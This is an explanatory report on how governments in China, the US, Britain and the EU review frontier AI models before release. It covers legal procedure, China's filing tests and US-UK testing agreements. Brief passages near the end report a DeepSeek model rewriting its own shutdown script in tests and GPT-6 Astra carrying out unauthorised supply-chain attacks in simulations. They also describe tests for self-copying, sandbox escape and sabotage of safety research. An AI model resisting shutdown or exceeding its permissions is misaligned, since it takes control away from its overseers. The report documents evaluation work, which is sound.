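# Government safety review of frontier AI models before release: how the rules are drafted, consulted on and enforced

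## What a pre-release review is and how its rules are made

A pre-release review of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is any examination by or for a government before the developer offers the model to the public. These reviews cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable yet built. A single frontier model can write software, explain chemistry and do office tasks, so nobody can list all its uses and misuses in advance. Reviewers therefore focus on what the model can do in a few dangerous fields, such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons, and on how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

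China has made developers register public chatbots since 2023. Britain and the United States have mostly relied on agreements with companies, and the European Union has a statute and an accompanying code of practice.

### Release, and why review comes before it

A new model usually reaches people in stages. The developer's own staff use it first, sometimes for months. The developer may then give selected customers a limited preview before opening access to the public through a website or programming interface, with the model still running on the company's servers. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall downloaded copies, and people who have those copies can train the safeguards away.

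*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines deployment as releasing AI systems as standalone models, applications or services, which excludes internal use. However, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The definition of release also determines when a review takes place. Under the US *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, June 2026), the government's window of up to 30 days comes before the developer's planned release to "trusted partners", organisations chosen to receive a model early, so it may close well before the public release.

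A prosecutor or plaintiff who acts after harm can point to a victim but has to prove who caused the injury. A reviewer has only a forecast of what people might do with the model. The American order uses both approaches. Section 3 sets up voluntary review before release, and section 4 directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Review might lead the developer to fix a safeguard, or give hospitals and utilities time to patch their software, before anyone attacks. But it also delays access for users who would have done no harm, and the forecast may be wrong.

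### The steps of a review

Someone must first decide whether a model needs review. The simplest test is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. In its first year, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) picked systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using training computation as one sign of ability, according to its 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The paper acknowledges that this method could miss dangerous models. The American order relies on measured ability instead. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified threshold of cyber skill to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Measured ability is a more direct sign of danger, but it can be tested only once a model works, and developers who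 cannot see the threshold have to ask the government whether their model meets it.

Testers next need access to the model, and the depth of that access varies a great deal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access covers all of the model's internal workings. Testers also need a version with fewer safeguards, because a model that refuses to explain an attack may still contain the knowledge needed to carry one out. UK AISI therefore asks for a "helpful only" version that has not been trained to refuse, and NIST reports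 that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Companies have reasons to limit access. A tester with grey-box access could work out a model's size and design, and a leaked list of weak points would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar precautions can probably contain those risks.

Testers are often more limited by time than by access. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen, records three working days for UK AISI with Claude Opus 4.6, and four weeks for the evaluation group METR between first access to GPT-5 and its release. An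 AI model compiled the list and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the figures are a rough guide. With three weeks or less, testers can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. But with a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the testers never saw.

For the testing itself, AI Security Institute staff described four methods:

- Automated evaluations put large sets of questions and tasks to the model, and other AI models grade the answers against experts' marking schemes.
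- Agent evaluations give the model tools and a goal, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system.
- In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous help or weak safeguards.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search, which comes nearest to measuring what the model adds to a real danger.

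The institute arranged this work in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. A worrying result triggers another one to two weeks of manual work. A large jump in ability calls for full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks, so this last tier does not fit into a week's access.

The testers then report their findings to the developer, which uses them to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to the UK government. Testers can be fairly sure that a model has a dangerous ability if they have watched the model use it. They can be less sure that the ability is absent, because a better prompt, more tools or further training might have drawn it out. Partly for this reason, UK AISI said in 2024 that the science was too young to certify any model as safe.

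Under a voluntary scheme, the company decides whether to release the model. Amazon's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has senior leadership review the safeguards report as part of a "go/no-go decision". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stronger arrangement in which a regulator authorises release based on independent tests. If the results fall short, the regulator can require more tests, safeguards or training.

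Reviewers follow up after release because models, and the ways people use them, keep changing. CAISI's agreements allow it to assess models already on the market. UK AISI's reasons for retesting a model include a major update, a new tool such as web search, and outsiders finding a new way around the safeguards.

### The ladder of legal force

Identical tests can carry very different legal weight. From the weakest rung to the strongest:

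- **Voluntary agreement.** The company submits its model by choice and may stop without breaking the law, as under CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **Duty to publish.** The developer must make its safety plans or results public, but no official need examine the model; California's Senate Bill 53, whose implementation Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, examine, is chiefly a law of this kind.
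- **Duty to notify.** The developer must tell an authority that a model exists, has crossed a threshold or has caused an incident.
- **Duty to be tested.** The developer must submit the model to evaluation, though a bad result does not by itself block release.
- **Licensing.** The developer may not release the model until an authority approves it, a system that *Certified Safe* (2024) advocates under the name "approval regulation".

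The name of a requirement does not always show how binding it is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governance arrangements in tiers, puts approval, licensing and filing requirements under a single criterion. Yet filing may mean only sending in a form, or it may mean waiting for an official's consent, which is effectively licensing. Where review is voluntary, the US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

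### Who writes the rules, and who can challenge them

A statute can create any of these levels, because a legislature can attach penalties to a release. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is the general law on how agencies make rules. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* explains that the act's definition of an agency excludes Congress. The act therefore does not require legislators to consult anyone, and they can choose whether to hold hearings or meet with companies. The enacted law is public. A company that it injures can ask a court to strike it down as unconstitutional, but has no case merely because the drafters listened to one side.

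When Congress has given an agency power to make binding rules, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires notice and comment. The agency announces the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its legal basis and its terms or substance. Interested people may then submit data, views or arguments. The agency considers them and issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. It must also answer significant comments (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*). To challenge the rule in court, a person must show a concrete injury that the rule caused and that a court could remedy. They can then argue that the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted in a way that was "arbitrary and capricious".

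The exceptions matter for AI because much of the case for review rests on national security. The act exempts military and foreign affairs functions, government contracts, and general statements of policy. An agency may also skip the procedure for "good cause", when consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and accept comments afterwards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of the major interim final rules it reviewed from January 2013 to January 2025. Judges do not always accept an agency's claim to an exception. Hart-Curran and Kranz describe a 2026 ruling in which a federal court rejected the foreign affairs exception for a rule on immigration appeals, because the government's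 theory would have covered nearly every immigration rule.

Export controls, the legal restrictions on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, fall almost entirely outside this system. The Export Controls Act of 2018 exempts most actions taken under it from notice and comment and from the usual court review. The President only has to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations.

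An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and cannot by itself create new legal duties for companies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that no statute or constitutional clause sets a general procedure for preparing one. By custom, the White House budget office, other interested agencies and the Justice Department review a draft, but presidents have skipped those steps without legal consequence, and outsiders have no right to comment. Orders with general legal effect must appear in the Federal Register. Lawsuits usually target the officials who carry out an order, arguing that their actions violate a statute or the Constitution. The June 2026 order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Publishing an order does not guarantee that officials will publish what they draft under it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models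 remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had still not released the voluntary framework it had finalised in August.

Companies may follow the European Union's codes of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for this work, "may invite" model providers and national authorities to help draw up a code. Civil society groups, academics and others may support the work. Under Recital 116, in the Act's preamble, the office consults such groups "where appropriate", so wide consultation is possible but not required. The AI Office and a board of national representatives must publish their assessment of whether a code is adequate. The binding duties are in the Act, so a company that does not join a code must show compliance by other means, as the European Commission states for its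 separate code on labelling AI-generated content. A provider fined by the Commission can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. A court challenge is much harder for an outsider who objects only to a code's wording, because the code is not binding.

A private agreement between a government and a company needs only their consent. They don't have to consult competitors or the public, and they largely decide what to disclose. CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders generally cannot enforce such an agreement, and if either party is free to withdraw, even the parties have little they can enforce in court.

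### Seven questions, worked on a new medicine

Tech Policy Press reported that, before the June 2026 order, some US officials likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The signed order rules out licensing. Medicine approval is still a useful example because it has long-settled answers to the questions any review scheme must address.

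1. **Which models does the scheme cover?** For medicines, the FDA's authority extends to every new drug that a company wants to sell in the United States. No threshold of expected danger applies.
2. **What access do reviewers get?** The company hands over the drug's chemistry, its manufacturing methods and the results of animal and human studies. Inspectors may visit factories and trial sites.
3. **For how long?** Trials usually take years. Once the FDA has accepted a standard application for a new compound, it aims to decide within ten months, or six for a priority drug.
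4. **What do they test?** The evidence must show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The company runs the trials and the agency checks them, whereas CAISI and UK AISI run tests of their own. A frontier model has no single stated use against which to weigh its risks.
5. **Who decides?** The FDA does, and the company may not market the drug without its approval.
6. **What follows a bad result?** The agency refuses approval and lists the deficiencies. The company can do more studies and apply again, contest the refusal or give up. If harm appears after approval, the FDA can require new warnings or withdraw the drug's approval.
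7. **What becomes public?** For an approved drug, the FDA publishes the label, the approval letter and much of its reviewers' reasoning, while trade secrets stay confidential.

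## China's registration rules, 2023 to 2026

China runs the longest-standing compulsory scheme for reviewing AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) administers the scheme, which grew out of the agency's work policing online content. From March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion had to assess their security and file details with the authorities. In January 2023 the filing duty spread to services that generate text, speech or images, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's guide to the rules. The CAC then turned to chatbots and other generative AI.

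### From draft to final text

The CAC published draft measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final Interim Measures on 10 July with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry, science and public security. The measures took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft and final texts in English translation, using DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

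| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Wording that could cover research and development | Services to the public only; research and internal use are exempt |
| Security assessment and filing | Every provider, before launch | Only services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people; no mention of "before" |
| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to improve accuracy |
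| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth and diversity | "Effective measures" to improve them |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | Provider signs a service agreement with registered users |
| Profiling | Ban on profiling users from what they enter | No such ban, but no collection of unnecessary personal information |
| Illegal output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
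| Addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None under the measures themselves |
| Political content | Output must reflect socialist core values | Providers and users must uphold them |

The change on accuracy mattered most to developers. Nobody can guarantee that every answer a language model gives is true, so a strict reading of the draft would have put every provider in breach. Other deletions had less effect than they appear to. For example, the deleted real-identity clause was based on the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force.

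TagAlliances' legal analysis, *China's new measures on generative AI services*, found the final text softer and friendlier to business than the draft. Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* relied on public statements by companies and legal experts for clues to what they had probably told the CAC, so nobody can firmly trace a particular change to a particular company. The final text was tougher in places, adding a duty to report illegal output and a power to block foreign services that break the rules. The clause on political content was almost unchanged.

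### How a service gets registered

A company offering its own generative AI service to the public goes through national filing, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes. An app that calls a model already on file through a programming interface needs only registration with the local office of the CAC. Under the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of completed filings, applicants for either procedure start at the local office, and a live app must display the name and number of the model it uses.

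Before filing, the provider assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document, it marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. If the provider did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts sign the report, which is submitted with the application.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for officials to respond, and the CAC's notice omits processing times and refusals, so applicants cannot tell from the public record how long a filing takes or how often one fails. For a large public chatbot, filing works much like licensing. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after the first group of companies had received clearance.

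### What the test measures

TC260-003 takes its name from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025 and kept nearly all the figures. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) lists the new standard's 41 drafting organisations. They include state institutes, universities and a research arm of the police ministry, but more than half are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, so companies subject to the test helped to write it.

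The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist core values, such as inciting subversion or harming the national image. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven the rights of other people. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter for sensitive uses such as medical information. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31, plus 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and refreshes them monthly. It then draws random samples:

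| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risk questions, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to risk questions, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
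| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

A provider must also drop any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

Two hypothetical text models, both with training data that passes, illustrate how the tests work. Reviewers find 940 of the first model's 1,000 answers acceptable, and the software accepts 925. The model refuses 290 of the 300 forbidden questions (97 percent) and 9 of the 300 permitted ones (3 percent), so it passes. The second model's developer has trained it to avoid anything political. It gives 990 acceptable answers by both counts and refuses 299 of the forbidden questions, but it fails because it also refuses 27 of the permitted ones (9 percent). The permitted questions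 must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse all political questions.

The 90 percent mark applies to all the risks together. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on one risk, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points. A shortfall also did not automatically end an application under the 2024 document. The provider could explain it and describe a plan to fix it, which left the decision to officials.

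### Political content and dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks is about malware, biological weapons or a model escaping human control. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to such dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, but set no test questions or pass marks for them. The 2025 standard dropped that passage. A request for a nerve agent recipe might still fall under "other content prohibited by laws", but the test would record only whether the model gave an unacceptable answer. Neither document calls for the "helpful only" version of a model that UK AISI requests.

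Officials have since paid more attention to these dangers. In September 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks and that the standards committee had issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). The previous version contained more than 30 measures for stages from development to use, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. These measures were guidelines and, unlike the filing test, had no pass marks.

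Outsiders have found behaviour that the filing test does not cover. In late November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with filters on, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### Registrations and penalties

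By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing and local offices had registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals had risen to 1,245 services and 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. These totals count services, so they don't show how many frontier models there are. Filings are concentrated in a few places, and Beijing alone had about 30 percent of filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

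Officials punish breaches of the Interim Measures under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue warnings, public criticism and correction orders, and suspend a service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The campaign covered AI abuses in general, so its totals do not measure how often officials punish companies for failing to register.

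The scheme has also spread to new products. The CAC now accepts filings for models that run on phones, and rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final companion rules were softer than the draft, as with the 2023 measures. Protection for children became stricter, however, with a ban on virtual partners for minors. Merits & Tree noted that the state planning agency wanted faster work on a general AI law.

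### Open-weight models

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer that publishes a model's weights but runs no service of its own appears to fall outside them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could stop such releases, so it must have judged the risk of recent ones acceptable. Open models win Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad and put pressure on expensive American rivals. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, since the state watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need costly hardware. He thinks the models' growing hacking ability might. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that other analysts warned in July 2026 that tighter rules could be imminent.

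In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would apply to transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

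Some companies were already registering their exports. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the commerce ministry's export registration for open release and overseas licensing, as reported in Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The registration covered models it had not yet released, so the state now has a checkpoint before some weights become public. MiniMax did not mention any safety test in its notice.

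DeepSeek has also set up an internal check, though it still makes the decision itself. ChinaTechNews reported that, under a policy published on 3 December 2026, the company no longer treats approval of a model for its hosted service as approval to release the weights for download, and will compare each candidate with the strongest open and closed models then available.

### What China's experience shows

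China's AI industry has grown quickly under compulsory registration. Generative AI had 602 million users there in December 2025, up 141.7 percent in a year (Cao 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*). Another 55,000 generative AI companies started up in the first half of 2026 (MLex, *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*). DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete abroad with the leading American companies. This is good evidence that an approval step need not halt an industry.

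China's experience is weaker evidence about reviews of dangerous capabilities, such as the pre-release reviews that some bills in the US Congress would require. China's scheme exempts research and internal use, lets providers test themselves and mostly concerns content. A company can put a few thousand test questions to a model far more quickly than specialists can study whether the model helps someone build a weapon. The growth figures also do not count the services that companies delayed or abandoned because of the rules.

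Critics of approval schemes can point to China, where a provider must show that its model avoids subversive content and gives acceptable answers about the political system, and where officials can delay a service without publishing a reason. Webster describes China's rules for domestically hosted services as unusually well developed on political censorship and monitoring, and notes that the models' weights also contain some political discipline. People who download the models abroad therefore receive some of it too.

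Control of public opinion was part of China's scheme from the start, so the scheme is a poor example of a safety review that drifted into censorship. The authorities already censored the internet and would probably have censored chatbots without a filing system. The warning for other countries is how easily the criteria can grow. The standard's list of 31 risks includes any other content that laws or regulations prohibit, so each new ban on speech becomes part of the test without an amendment to the standard.

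## Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain, 2023 to 2026

China legally required companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public. Britain and the United States instead asked companies to let government scientists test new models before release. By May 2026, five leading American developers had agreements with the US government. The United States also tried compulsory reporting for about fifteen months, and Britain promised a law but has not yet passed it.

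### Promises, institutes and the first agreements

In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to let independent experts do part of the testing. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments did not assign the testing to any government body and carried no penalty for breaking them.

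Britain launched UK AISI in November 2023, at its summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its posts. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), now called CAISI, grew out of an executive order of October 2023. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models.

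In August 2024 the American institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do and are usually not binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. It did not announce agreements with any other developer for another twenty months.

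### Compulsory reporting, 2023 to 2025

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Models with added safeguards still met the definition. Since an executive order cannot create new duties for companies by itself, section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from companies to prepare industry for national defence.

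Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Those tests covered biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. The order gave the government no power to test a model or delay its release.

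The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register, under the title *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would notify the bureau each quarter of relevant work they had done or planned to do in the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer.

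The proposal kept the reporting threshold for models at 10^26 operations but raised the threshold for a cluster's networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* reported that the bureau expected the rule to affect only a few well-resourced companies, which would risk civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply.

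Because the Defense Production Act concerns national defence, the bureau had to justify its safety questions as defence questions. It argued that the military could not rely on models that behaved unpredictably, and that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who might use AI to develop weapons. This argument fits questions about cyberattacks and stolen weights fairly well, but it would have been a weak basis for regulating risks with little connection to defence.

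The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. The bureau asked in particular how often companies should report, how to collect and store the sensitive information, and where to set the thresholds. Commenters had less influence over what companies would report, because the executive order had already fixed most of that. The bureau planned to publish every comment not marked as confidential. The memoranda signed that August had not been opened to public comment.

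The bureau never issued a final rule, so it never had to answer the comments. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The compulsory arrangement did not last because it rested on that order and Congress had not written it into law. The voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not depend on the order, and they survived.

### The agreements of May 2026

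The Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025, and observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI development. But it kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026, the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan.

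*US to assess new AI models before their release*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Star, traced the policy change to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had declined to release to the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities.

The table shows what NIST has announced about the American agreements. NIST's notices are only a few paragraphs long and leave out most of the terms that would matter in a dispute.

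| Subject | Announced | Not in the notices |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access before and after public release | How many days or weeks testers get |
| Models | "Major new models" (2024 agreements) | Who decides which models count |
| Safeguards | Developers frequently supply versions with few or none | Whether they have to |
| Testers | Experts from several agencies may take part, including in classified settings | Who may see a company's secrets |
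| Results | Feedback to developers and "voluntary product improvements" | What happens if a developer ignores a serious finding |
| Ending | Flexible drafting, to keep up with advances in AI | How either side can withdraw |

Amazon and Meta signed the White House commitments in 2023 but were not among the five companies with announced agreements in May 2026. Axios reported that Chris Fall had recently become the centre's director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days.

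In September 2025, UK AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and that December it signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced on the same day as the American agreements, covers dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI risks.

### Britain's promised bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. After it won the election, the new government repeated the aim in vaguer terms in that July's King's Speech, which sets out plans for legislation. More than two years later, ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

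In October 2026 the British government announced a package of AI security measures that included changes to legislation and new incident response arrangements (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The same month it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament adopts it, developers could be legally required to let the government test their systems.

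The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, wants more than that. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. These include the lack of a legal power to access models and of controls on how companies use them internally, and the need for safety evidence before release and for a power to stop a dangerous system. A right to inspect would fill only some of these gaps, since an inspector who finds a serious danger also needs the authority to act on it.

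### What the testers look for

By late 2025 UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its tests of dangerous abilities fall into three broad fields.

The ability to carry out cyberattacks is the easiest to measure, because software can check whether an attack worked. Testers usually run an agent evaluation, which gives the model tools such as a command line and programs for taking software apart. The model writes a command, the test software runs it inside a sealed environment, and the model sees the result before choosing its next command. This continues until the model succeeds or reaches a limit on time or messages.

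**Biological and chemical weapons.** Testers cannot let a model make a real weapon, so they use substitutes. Some substitutes are questions about ordinary laboratory work that would also help someone make a pathogen. UK AISI has examined whether AI coding agents can rebuild specialised biological design tools from published papers. If the agents can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection.

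**Loss of control.** Testers study what a model might do against its users' wishes. UK AISI has built tests of whether models can copy themselves to other machines or break out of a sealed environment, and has examined whether they would sabotage safety research. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install.

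Comparing models with human experts helps to show how much a score matters. UK AISI estimates how long each cyber task would take an expert, then finds the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 it calculated that this length, at 80 percent reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. Later models exceeded the faster trend.

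The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* warns that such results come from controlled tests and do not measure the danger in real use.

### An early joint test: OpenAI's o1

Shortly before OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, the two institutes each ran their own tests of its cyber, biological and software skills (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They compared o1 with models already public, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a new model can do no more than those already available, its release probably adds little danger.

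The American institute's main cyber test used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. Each model tried every challenge ten times and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. The institute reported the average success rate for single attempts and the share of challenges the model solved at least once in ten attempts. The second figure is a better guide to what a patient attacker could achieve. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and sorted them by difficulty.

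| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US challenges, average for one attempt | 35% | 30% |
| US challenges, solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| UK challenges at "technical non-expert" level, ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, ten attempts | 46% | 46% |

In the ten-attempt American test, o1 solved 18 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. This lead of 10 percentage points is only slightly larger than the standard error on o1's score, which is about 8 points by the institutes' own formula. On the easier British challenges, o1 did worse than an existing model. The cyber results suggest that o1 was about as dangerous as models already on the market.

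The score may have understated what o1 could do. The early version had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers changed their software to work around this. They also spent far less on each task than hiring a person would have cost. Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency judged how realistic the tasks were by reading records of the attempts.

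The institutes shared their first findings on o1 with OpenAI before the model's release and published a report about two weeks after it. They said that nobody should take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety report but left out the results.

### The Zero Energy test

By late 2026 the institute's cyber tests were much harder. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model must break into by chaining many steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range modelled on a small, weakly defended company network. UK AISI estimated the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

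The institute spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the builders had planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model had to find its own way in.

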